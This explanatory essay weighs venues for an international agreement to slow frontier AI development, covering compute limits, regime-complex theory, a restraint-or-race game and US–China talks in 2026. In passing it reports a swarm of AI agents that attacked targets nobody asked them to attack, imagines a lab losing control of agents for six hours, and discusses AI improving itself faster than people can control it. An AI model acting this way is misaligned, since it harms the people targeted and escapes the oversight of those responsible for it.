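# Choosing a venue for an international agreement to slow AI development

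## What a slowdown agreement would need from its venue

A slowdown agreement is an international commitment to limit how fast companies and governments develop more capable AI. None exists as of December 2026. The strictest version would be a pause, or temporary halt, while milder versions would let development continue more slowly. Proposals for such an agreement concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models.

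A venue is the body or channel through which states negotiate an agreement, house it, check compliance with it or enforce it, and one agreement may use different venues for these tasks. The United States and China could negotiate alone, or the United States could gather a group of allies. States could also turn to the United Nations, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies), the Council of Europe (a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union) or the G20 group of large economies. The best choice depends a good deal on what the parties want to restrict, since compliance with some limits can be checked from satellite photographs and compliance with others only from a company's internal logs.

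### What an agreement could restrict

The most familiar idea is a limit on training runs. A developer trains a model by adjusting its internal numbers using huge quantities of data, and engineers measure the work in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. States could forbid runs above some number of operations, or allow them only with permission. Similar thresholds already have milder uses. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train counts as a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes a proposal that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made in June 2026. Outside assessors would test powerful models above a compute threshold, and the state could block or reverse the release of any that posed an unacceptable risk.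 That threshold would determine only which models must be tested, but a slowdown agreement could use one to cap the size of training runs.

Companies now use their models to help build the next ones, and a waiting period would delay that use. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes keeping a significantly stronger model out of that work for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and letting a qualified agency lengthen the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. If the wait began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment. On the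 same forecasting model, that would delay the two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions, so the comparison between measures is more useful than any single figure.

An agreement could also restrict automated AI research directly. The fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can understand or control them. Gizmodo quotes Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief executive and chief scientist of OpenAI, who expect AI doing AI research to become "the determining factor of the pace of progress" within a few years. Lifland favours capping the compute that companies may spend on such research, partly because the group also estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while research continued, would put off dangerous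 capabilities by only two or three days (Lifland thinks the figure slightly low). If that is roughly right, an agreement that covered only the largest training runs would not prevent most of the acceleration, and inspectors would have to see how companies use a model before its existence is public.

Parties could also cap how many advanced AI chips each of them adds in a year. The effect would be gradual, because the chips already in data centres would keep running, but the cap would eventually limit training, research and commercial use together. Export controls have a similar effect, but one side imposes them. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, an openly hostile piece, Shultz (2026) reports that Amodei recommends the United States sell China neither AI chips nor the machines that make them. A mutual cap is harder to get. Salib (2026), in *How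 to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

### Why compute is the usual object of control

Most of these limits depend on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Compute governance means regulating chips, data centres and large training runs in order to control AI development. Developers also need data and good algorithms, but these can be copied across a border in seconds, and nobody will find anything missing. Chips are physical objects, and frontier developers need at least tens of thousands of them, in buildings that draw as much power as a town. Few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, mainly in Taiwan, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that TSMC needs.

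Chips are also easy to reason about. The size of a training run is roughly

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time.

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If training achieves 40 per cent of that peak, 10,000 of these chips perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day and reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ in 29 days. One thousand chips would need most of a year. An inspector who knows how many chips a developer has and how long they have run can therefore put an upper bound on the computation used for training, without seeing the developer's code.

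Two things limit the bound's usefulness. Algorithms improve, so a fixed number of operations produces a stronger model each year, and a ceiling on operations will gradually stop constraining model strength unless someone updates it. The same chips can also both serve customers and run research experiments, so a venue that can only count chips could not check whether a company is keeping to a waiting period.

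### How the question reached governments in 2026

Calls for a slowdown go back at least to 2023, when Elon Musk, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes that idea as premature because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from extra time with them.

Anthropic revived the question of a slowdown in June 2026, arguing that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must determine the rules. By the end of July, the US government had shown that it could make individual companies suspend or delay models. Export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks,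 Fortune (2026) reported, and officials' findings about an OpenAI model had forced the company to delay its full release.

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives 1,224 signers; the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including Amodei and Pachocki. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out that they were asking for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown yet. The signers reasoned that every company and every country faces competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem the same way.

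Amodei's essay of 12 September went further. Amodei had changed his mind because of the speed at which AI was starting to improve AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-like access to its work, and governments should require the same of its rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the essay's publication. *Who Should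 Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) lists Altman and Musk among those who responded favourably.

Amodei's passages on other countries matter most for the choice of venue. In the September essay, as Shultz quotes it, he says any American slowdown must be "limited by the lead" that American companies hold over authoritarian states, chiefly China, because beyond that point projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He keeps the same priorities in the November essay, where he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants the United States to seek coordination with China without loosening export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei backs three American bills on chips. A slowdown on these terms could start with American law and a group of friendly states, and bring China in later if at all.

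Lifland and Amodei disagree because they have different estimates of how long the slowdown must last. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on making AI safe. Lifland thinks the slowdown must last many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and concludes that an international deal is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research first, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then negotiate. If the longer estimate is right, the venue needs to include China from the start.

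President Trump rejected the calls at once. On 13 September he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings, allowed that some guardrails were possible, and said of the American lead over China that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Competition with China is a serious argument against slowing alone, but it has less force against a slowdown that binds China too, unless one also expects China to cheat. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objected that companies that want to go slower do not need the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Each company can slow itself, but the signers of the July letter were worried about what its competitors would do next, and Amodei adds that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

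On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Congress has been no quicker to act, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged significant legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind nonetheless asked for strict limits again, all on the same day, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported on 2 December in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. The closest governments have come to a result is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House agreed with China in September and Amodei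 welcomed in a footnote, but it places no limits on AI development.

### The jobs of a venue

For a slowdown agreement to work, someone has to bring rivals together to negotiate, and someone has to write rules precise enough that a breach is recognisable. Verification, or checking that parties keep their commitments, needs inspectors with technical skill and a right of entry. Enforcement needs a body, or a group of states, able to penalise breaches. Because algorithms improve, someone also has to revise the thresholds and waiting periods, probably every few months.

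States can divide this work among several organisations, as they did for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Diplomats negotiated the treaty in an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, where the co-chairs, the United States and the Soviet Union, submitted identical drafts in 1967. The UN General Assembly commended the final text in 1968. Verification fell to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, which was founded in 1957 and already had inspectors. The treaty contains no penalties. When the agency's board finds a breach, it reports to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006 after such a report. The parties review the treaty every five years. Amending it is close to impossible, but the agency's board strengthened inspections in 1997 by approving a separate protocol, which each state could accept or decline. An AI agreement would need a much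 faster way to change its rules.

The candidate venues start from very different positions. A club here is a limited group of states that accept obligations in return for shared benefits that outsiders do not get.

| Venue | Members | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | The two states | No standing body; the two governments decide whether a deal binds them in law or only politically |
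| Club led by the United States | The states that Washington invites and that accept | None beyond what members grant it; members act through national law, such as export controls |
| United Nations | 193 states, including the United States and China | General Assembly resolutions on AI would be recommendations; Security Council decisions can bind all members, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each hold a veto; treaties bind the states that ratify them |
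| OECD | 38 states at the end of 2025, including the United States but not China | Decisions bind members that do not abstain; recommendations bind nobody |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; outsiders may join some treaties, including its 2024 convention on AI | Treaties bind the states that ratify them |
| G20 | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union; the United States and China both belong | No charter and no permanent secretariat; its declarations are political commitments |
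| Several bodies together | Different for each body | Each body keeps its own powers, and none automatically outranks the others |

Three criteria matter most in comparing venues. The first is speed, which is the time from the opening of talks until rules bind the states that host frontier developers, plus the time it later takes to change those rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took more than four years from the first American draft to its entry into force. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, notes that AI models took only four years to go from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI developers.

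A body has legitimacy when the people affected by its rules accept its right to make them. A slowdown agreement would affect far more people than the citizens of countries with frontier companies. Karpf objects to the September essay on grounds of legitimacy, arguing that whatever the merits of a slower pace, the head of the company that is winning the race is a strange person to set it. Two governments that set the pace for everyone else would face a similar objection.

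Enforcement means consequences for parties that break the rules and for states that stay outside them. A country that never signed could invite developers to build data centres on its territory. If the agreement punished only its own members, they would then have a reason to leave.

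## How states choose among overlapping institutions

No treaty assigns AI to any one of these bodies, and no court has authority over all of them to decide which should handle a slowdown agreement. Governments have faced the same situation over seeds, refugees, election monitoring and drug patents. Researchers who studied those cases understand fairly well what states do when several institutions could take up one problem, but they are less sure who gains.

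### Regime complexes

In international relations, a regime is the set of rules and procedures that states expect one another to follow on some issue. Researchers used to study regimes one at a time. Raustiala and Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), argued that this approach no longer worked, using the ownership of plant genes as their example. For centuries anyone could take a seed or a cutting and breed from it. When biotechnology made genes valuable, seed and drug companies wanted patents on their products, and the countries where the wild plants grew wanted a share of the profits. By the 1990s five separate sets of international rules applied to plant genes, including a convention on plant breeders' rights, an agreement at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the trade system's rules on intellectual property and the Convention on Biological Diversity.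 Different people negotiated each one, and a decision in one did not automatically bind or override the others.

Raustiala and Victor called this a regime complex, "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". They conjectured that rules already in force always limit what negotiators can write, that negotiators look for the forum that suits them best, and that rules conflict where two regimes meet. They also expected governments that cannot rewrite several treaties at once to agree on vague wording and work out its meaning when they apply it. Vague wording would be especially damaging to a slowdown agreement, because inspectors can only check a limit that has a number or a date in it.

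*The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018) identifies the lack of hierarchy among overlapping institutions as their most important feature. Inside a country, a court or legislature can settle a clash between two rules, but no body has the agreed authority to do this among countries. The UN Charter contains a clause giving it priority over other treaties, for example, while the European Union's Court of Justice insists that EU law and human rights obligations prevail over conflicting international law. A government can therefore excuse itself from one body's rule by pointing to another's. If the G20 adopted a 90-day waiting period for powerful new models and a group of allies adopted a 30-day one, a member of both could wait 30 days and maintain that it was honouring an international commitment.

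Much of the harm from overlapping institutions comes from disagreement among governments. Alter and Meunier (2009), in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, do not expect overlap to matter when governments agree on the problem and the remedy, because they will quickly reconcile the rules. When governments disagree, some of them block attempts to clear up the ambiguity, and each then follows the reading it prefers. Creating a single body for AI would not bring the United States and China any closer to agreement on whether to slow development.

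### Moving between venues

A government that goes forum shopping picks the institution most likely to give it the decision it wants. Judith Kelley's study of election monitoring, in the collection that Alter and Meunier introduced, describes governments that sought out the observers they expected to be most lenient. In AI diplomacy, Canada and France proposed an international panel in 2018, the United States vetoed it at the G7, and the negotiations moved to the OECD, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020). Christina Davis, who wrote on trade for the same collection as Kelley, suspects that states have a real choice of forum less often than scholars think.

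A state engaged in regime shifting wants to change the whole system and expects to need several rounds, whereas a forum shopper can stop after one favourable decision. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Regime Shifting* (2004), used the term for how developing countries responded to patent rules. They moved rule-making to other institutions, produced new rules there, and then used those rules to press for changes in the institution where they had lost.

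States that cannot reform an institution sometimes build a rival to it. China and its partners set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank after the established powers resisted most of the changes they wanted at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Germany led a group that founded the International Renewable Energy Agency because the existing energy agency favoured countries with strong fossil-fuel and nuclear industries. Faude and Parizek (2020), in *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*, classify founding a rival institution and regime shifting as collective strategies, which, unlike forum shopping, require like-minded states to act together and are much more likely to succeed when a major power leads.

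Faude and Parizek model two groups of states, one content with an existing institution and one not. Creating a rival body nearly always leaves both groups worse off at first, because the founders bear the expense of setting it up and the two sets of rules lead states to behave differently. But that expense shows the old institution's defenders that the founders are serious, which they cannot tell from internal complaints because these are easy to make. The two groups may then bargain their way back to common rules. The model treats the groups as equally powerful, and the paper's two case studies are meant only to show that the mechanism is plausible. The delay would be a problem for AI. A ten-year split is tolerable in development banking, but frontier models might change beyond recognition before the two sides agreed on common rules again.

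### Use, select, change, create

Building a new institution is the last thing most governments try. Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013), describe a sequence of four steps:

1. **Use.** States take the problem to the institution that everyone regards as the obvious place for it. When a new virus appears, they go to the World Health Organization.
2. **Select.** If several institutions could plausibly handle the problem, states choose among them, and this is where forum shopping happens. A trade dispute in North America could go to the regional trade agreement or to the World Trade Organization (WTO).
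3. **Change.** If none of them fits, states revise the basic rules of one, as members of the European Union have done in successive treaties.
4. **Create.** If no existing body will do even after revision, states found a new one. This is rare and likeliest after a breakdown or a major crisis. The World Bank and NATO came out of the years around the end of the Second World War.

Jupille and colleagues think governments lack the information and foresight to do what standard theory assumes, which is to survey every option, work out the distant consequences of each and pick the best. In their account, governments start with what exists, ask whether it gives acceptable results, and go to the next step only if it does not. Each further step takes more effort and has less predictable results, so most searches end early. The resulting institution is good enough by the governments' own standards,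 but may be far from the best available.

The book's oldest case shows how slow the last step can be. By the middle of the nineteenth century, merchants in Egypt were asking for an international system to resolve commercial disputes, but the Mixed Courts of Egypt opened only in 1876, after long negotiations among the trading powers. The courts were deciding nearly 24,000 cases a year by the mid-1920s and lasted until 1949. Jupille and colleagues report that their cases confirm the staying power of existing institutions. However, all the cases come from commerce, and it is easier to recognise afterwards that an institution was "good enough" than to predict that it will be.

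No existing body is the obvious venue for limits on AI development, so the first step is doubtful for a slowdown agreement. A threat to peace would normally go to the UN Security Council, while work on principles for AI has gone to the OECD and many other bodies. The theory suggests that governments will extend the role of one of these bodies, or of a channel such as the US–China incident hotline, well before they create an international AI agency. Alter and Raustiala point out that leaders can take credit for belonging to institutions that address a problem on paper. A summit declaration might therefore satisfy the governments that signed it without affecting how fast anyone trains a model, and the theory suggests they would then stop looking for a venue.

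Jupille and colleagues found that when governments could not foresee how unevenly a new institution would distribute its benefits, they agreed fairly quickly and fought over revisions later. Nobody knows which country will lead in AI in five years, which may make an early deal easier to reach. But the limits would need frequent revision, so disputes would soon follow.

### How intellectual property rules moved from forum to forum

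States used most of these manoeuvres on patent and copyright rules within about thirty years. In the 1970s developing countries wanted looser patent rules as part of a campaign for a fairer world economy, and the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), where they held a majority, took up intellectual property. Rich countries resisted and pushed the subject towards the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the specialised UN agency for patents and copyright.

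Neither side got what it wanted from WIPO. Developing countries asked for changes to the Paris Convention, the main patent treaty, that would let them restrict patents and license other firms to make patented drugs. Rich countries first tried to prevent any weakening of patent protection, then asked for it to be strengthened. The talks had failed by 1985. In 1979, an attempt to add a code against counterfeit goods to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty that preceded the WTO, had also failed.

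American companies then worked to turn intellectual property into a trade issue, and Sell (2010), in *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy*, describes their campaign in Washington. A company that suspected foreign copying used to complain to the local US embassy, which handled each case separately. Reforms to trade policy in the 1970s gave business a formal advisory role, and later laws made weak protection of American patents and copyrights a ground for trade action. The film industry also lobbied for more staff at the US trade office. In 1986 the US Trade Representative, Clayton Yeutter, complained that Canada, Europe and Japan felt no pressure from their own industries to put the subject into the trade talks, and there was no hope of a deal without their support. American copyright firms were also wary, because negotiators might trade away their interests.

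The campaign succeeded in 1994 with the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), one of the founding treaties of the WTO. Helfer, in an essay for Alter and Meunier's collection, identifies two features of the WTO that WIPO lacked. A country that wanted to join had to accept the whole package of agreements, including strong patent rules, and a member that broke those rules risked losing a case before the WTO's judges and then facing trade sanctions. The United States, the European Communities, Japan and Canada had kept developing countries out of the main drafting sessions. Sell reports that even the agreement's architects were surprised at how much they got.

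Developing countries responded by taking their objections to the World Health Organization, the Food and Agriculture Organization, the biodiversity convention and the UN's human rights bodies. These institutions existed to promote health, food, conservation or rights, so their staff and members were more sympathetic to limits on patents. The United States had never ratified the biodiversity convention, and rich countries sent officials to the other bodies from ministries that cared less about patents than their trade negotiators did. Campaign groups, which the WTO kept at a distance, could take part. These efforts produced resolutions and treaties that contradicted TRIPS, or at least gave governments an argument for interpreting it loosely.

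More than fifty developing countries then took the argument back to the WTO. At its 2001 ministerial meeting in Doha, they asked for easier access to patented medicines, citing positions that the health and human rights bodies had already endorsed. Those endorsements let them present the request as an effort to reconcile two sets of international rules, so it looked less like an attempt to escape a treaty they had signed. The WTO declared that TRIPS should not stop members from protecting public health. It relaxed the rules on licensing medicines in 2003 and in 2005 agreed to amend the treaty.

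Meanwhile, the United States and the European Union had moved to bilateral and regional trade deals, in which a poor country often negotiated alone with a much larger economy. Partners had to accept stricter intellectual property protection than TRIPS required in return for better market access. For instance, TRIPS let each country design its own system for protecting new plant varieties, but under pressure from trade agreements several countries gave up that freedom and passed laws that suited foreign seed companies.

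### Who gains from many venues

Drezner (2007), in *Regime Proliferation and World Politics*, accepts that a single clear regime restrains powerful states, because everyone can recognize a breach of its rules and a state that breaks them loses some of its reputation. Drezner argues that adding more institutions gradually returns power to strong states. When many rules could apply, none stands out as the standard, so a state can break one and claim to follow another, as when the United States and the European Union each cited a different agreement in their dispute over genetically modified food. Working through a dozen treaties also takes lawyers and technical experts, and rich governments have far more of them. All states can shop for a forum, but only a few can found new ones and enforce their decisions.

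The Doha declaration was the hardest case for this argument, since the United States and the European Union disliked the outcome and had other forums available. Drezner argues that they had unusually strong reasons not to leave. The meeting took place two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Washington badly wanted to launch a new round of trade talks to show that globalisation would continue. Once that pressure eased, the United States complicated the declaration's implementation and wrote stricter patent terms into bilateral treaties. In 2006 Oxfam concluded that "little has changed".

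Helfer reads the same history differently. He argues that developing countries had little influence in the WTO when they negotiated there alone, and that their work in friendlier bodies gave them a common position and a legal argument they would otherwise have lacked. Alter and Meunier similarly think the poorer countries secured more flexibility than American and European patent owners would have liked. Drezner and Helfer largely agree on the events but compare them with different alternatives. Drezner's alternative is one well-ordered regime that binds everybody, while Helfer's is the single forum that actually existed, which the rich countries ran. Sell's account also complicates Drezner's emphasis on power, because the United States already had an enormous market when it lost in 1979, and it won after a decade of coalition-building at home and abroad.

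Drezner's argument seems more accurate for AI development. The compliance of the United States and China matters most, and each is strong enough to leave a body whose limits begin to harm its interests. Weaker states could use sympathetic institutions to shape the terms and demand a share of the benefits, but a resolution at a health or human rights body would not stop a training run. The Netherlands and Taiwan are exceptions despite their size, because ASML and TSMC are based there.

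### Whether to centralise

The obvious remedy for forum shopping is centralisation, in which a single global body has authority over an issue. The alternative is fragmentation, a patchwork of bodies that differ in scope, membership and often rules. Cihon and colleagues tested the case for centralising AI governance as a whole against the record of trade, environmental and other institutions, and identified six considerations.

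| Consideration | Which way it points | An example from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | Towards a central body | Negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of colliding with the WTO |
| Efficiency and participation | Towards a central body | Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements strain the staff and budgets of poorer states |
| Slowness and brittleness | Away from it | The International Labour Organization struggled to reform its own rule-making in the 1990s |
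| Breadth against depth | Away from it | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote |
| Forum shopping | Either way | Campaigners took landmines out of a slow forum and won a ban; rich states took patents to the WTO |
| Policy coordination | Either way | The ozone treaty encouraged refrigerants that warm the climate; separate trade treaties grew together into the WTO, but over decades |

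Every treaty faces a trade-off between breadth, meaning how many states take part, and depth, meaning how much it demands of them. The trade-off is a bigger problem for a central body, whose whole advantage is to have both wide membership and strong rules. Cihon and colleagues expect it to get one or the other. They also expect AI to be a difficult subject for a new central institution. Talks tend to go slowly when a few states have far more at stake in a technology than the rest, or when companies know much more about it than governments, and both are true of AI.

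"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" warns most strongly against a badly designed central body. The companies it regulates might capture it, or it might lack the authority to adapt when the technology changes, and it could still survive for decades. In that time it would absorb diplomatic attention and give governments a reason to reject better proposals. If it failed in public, it could also discredit the next attempt. The paper concludes that locking in such a body "may pose a fate worse than fragmentation". A patchwork of institutions is harder to ruin all at once. The paper suggests sunset clauses, which end an agreement on a fixed date unless the parties renew it, regular renegotiation, and rules that members can add in modules.

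A slowdown agreement escapes some of these objections because it covers much less than AI governance as a whole. Cihon and colleagues mention that a central body could deal only with a linked group of issues, such as computing hardware. Their warning about lock-in, if anything, applies more strongly to a slowdown agreement, because a central body with authority over training runs alone could become the official answer to the problem while automated AI research continued outside its mandate. Their other main recommendation, made in 2020, was to watch for now whether the existing bodies organise themselves, which is harder to do at the present pace of AI development.

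### What a venue has to change between two rivals

In a simple game, two states each decide whether to restrain AI development or race. If both restrain, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets T and the other gets 0. What the chosen venue has to supply depends almost entirely on the size of T.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, T |
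| **A races** | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose first that T is 2, so that racing ahead alone is worth less than a shared slowdown. If both states are restraining, neither gains by switching, since 3 is more than 2. Mutual racing is stable too, because a state that stops alone falls from 1 to 0. What each should do depends on the probability p that the other restrains:

- restraint yields 3p
- racing yields 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

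If p is a state's confidence that the other will show restraint, restraint is worth 3p and racing is worth 1 + p, so restraint is the better choice when p is above one half. At 60 per cent confidence, restraint is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6. At 40 per cent, restraint is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so two states that would both prefer a slowdown race because they doubt each other. A venue can solve this problem with assurance alone, such as credible inspections or a count of each side's chips, if it raises each state's confidence above one half.

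If T is 4, the game is the prisoner's dilemma. Restraint still yields 3p, but racing now yields 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, which is better by exactly 1 whatever the other side does. Perfect inspections alone would not help, because a state that knew its rival was restraining would still gain by racing, so the venue also has to provide a penalty. If a lone racer loses F, mutual restraint becomes stable when 4 − F is less than 3, so F must be greater than 1.

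Even with a penalty for racing alone, each state needs assurance that the other will hold back. A penalty of 2 cuts the lone racer's payoff to 2 and turns the second game into the first, where restraint is the better choice only if the probability p that the other state holds back exceeds one half. A penalty of 1.5 raises this threshold to two thirds, and in general p must exceed 1/F, where F is the penalty. If only half of all breaches are detected and penalized, a penalty of 2 averages 1, and restraint no longer has an advantage.

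People who disagree about a slowdown often disagree about T. President Trump's picture of AI as a race with one winner implies a high T. Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to harm the country that builds it as much as any other would put T at 2 or lower. Governments act on their own estimates, so shared scientific evidence about the dangers could move a state from the second game to the first without any sanction. The two governments may also estimate T differently. If only one thinks T is 4, only that one needs to be threatened with a penalty, but the other will also race until it believes the threat works.

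The game is played only once, and it leaves out other countries and bargaining over terms. Real rivals meet again, and each can punish a breach by going back to racing. Suppose each would then race permanently, and values the next round at a fraction δ of the present one. A state that cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, and those losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. They exceed the gain when δ is above one third, so two patient states could sustain restraint without an outside enforcer if each could see what the other was doing. The threat fails if a single round of racing decides the contest, because the loser then has no way to retaliate.

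## The case for starting with the United States and China

Even if two rivals would both prefer a slowdown, neither will hold back without credible inspections and perhaps penalties. The simplest way to arrange these is for the United States and China to negotiate directly. They would agree on limits and inspect each other, and other states could join later.

Most of what an agreement would have to control is in the United States and China. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. In a 2025 dataset of large AI computing clusters, the research group Epoch AI located about three quarters of the capacity in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's clusters, so the exact shares are uncertain, but no third country came close.

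Bargaining is also easier with fewer parties. A negotiation among n parties contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs whose interests may conflict, which means one pair for two governments, 210 for the 21 members of the G20 and 18,528 for the 193 members of the United Nations. Two governments can also keep their talks private, which matters because a useful agreement would require each to reveal where its data centres are and how many chips they hold. Either might disclose that to one rival under strict rules, but would be very unlikely to disclose it to 191 other states. And when better algorithms make a threshold obsolete, two governments can change it by exchanging letters.

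The final argument is that an agreement needs both countries from the start. A treaty without China would leave American companies afraid, as Amodei is, of losing their lead while they waited. One without the United States would exclude most of the compute. Britain or Brazil could join a year or two late without doing much damage.

### What the two governments have set up

The Biden administration held one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to start a new AI dialogue between their governments. During Xi's state visit to Washington that September, they announced the dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ slightly.

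| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

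"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than any human, and the American text does not use it in that sense. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the new term, but Beijing kept using "AI". The difference does little harm while officials only exchange views, but a limit on development would need a single definition of the systems it covers.

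Neither text commits anyone to restrict anything. The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The incident channel adds something, but not much so far. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Nobody outside the two governments knows, for example, whether Beijing would be expected to alert Washington if a Chinese laboratory lost control of a group of agents for six hours and then stopped them.

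### Why the talks run through the Treasury

The AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the September exchanges as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Economic officials meeting in New York before the summit discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the main public voice on the dialogue for the American side.

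This arrangement has advantages because the trade officials already meet regularly and have direct access to their presidents. They also have things to exchange, since the two governments have set up a Board of Trade that is working on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of imports on each side. A government that gains less from an AI limit could accept it in return for better terms on something else, and each side could withdraw those terms if the other cheated. In the game where a side does best by racing alone, some such penalty is necessary. The present tariff cuts are probably too small to supply it. AI companies spend far more than $30 billion a year on data centres, and a government that expected to win the race would be unlikely to stop in return for cheaper farm exports.

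A quarrel about something else could stop the AI talks. In August 2022 China cancelled military talks and suspended climate talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to the island. The present trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal among the things that could upset relations. Trade negotiators also tend to settle easy matters first. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, thought farm trade would be much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results on farm trade could build trust.

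### What Shenzhen produced

On 10 November, before the leaders' next meeting, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

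Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring to "any military decisions" and then, in the same sentence, to "major military actions", which leaves the scope open. A rule about major actions would not cover a drone that picks its own targets in a small engagement.

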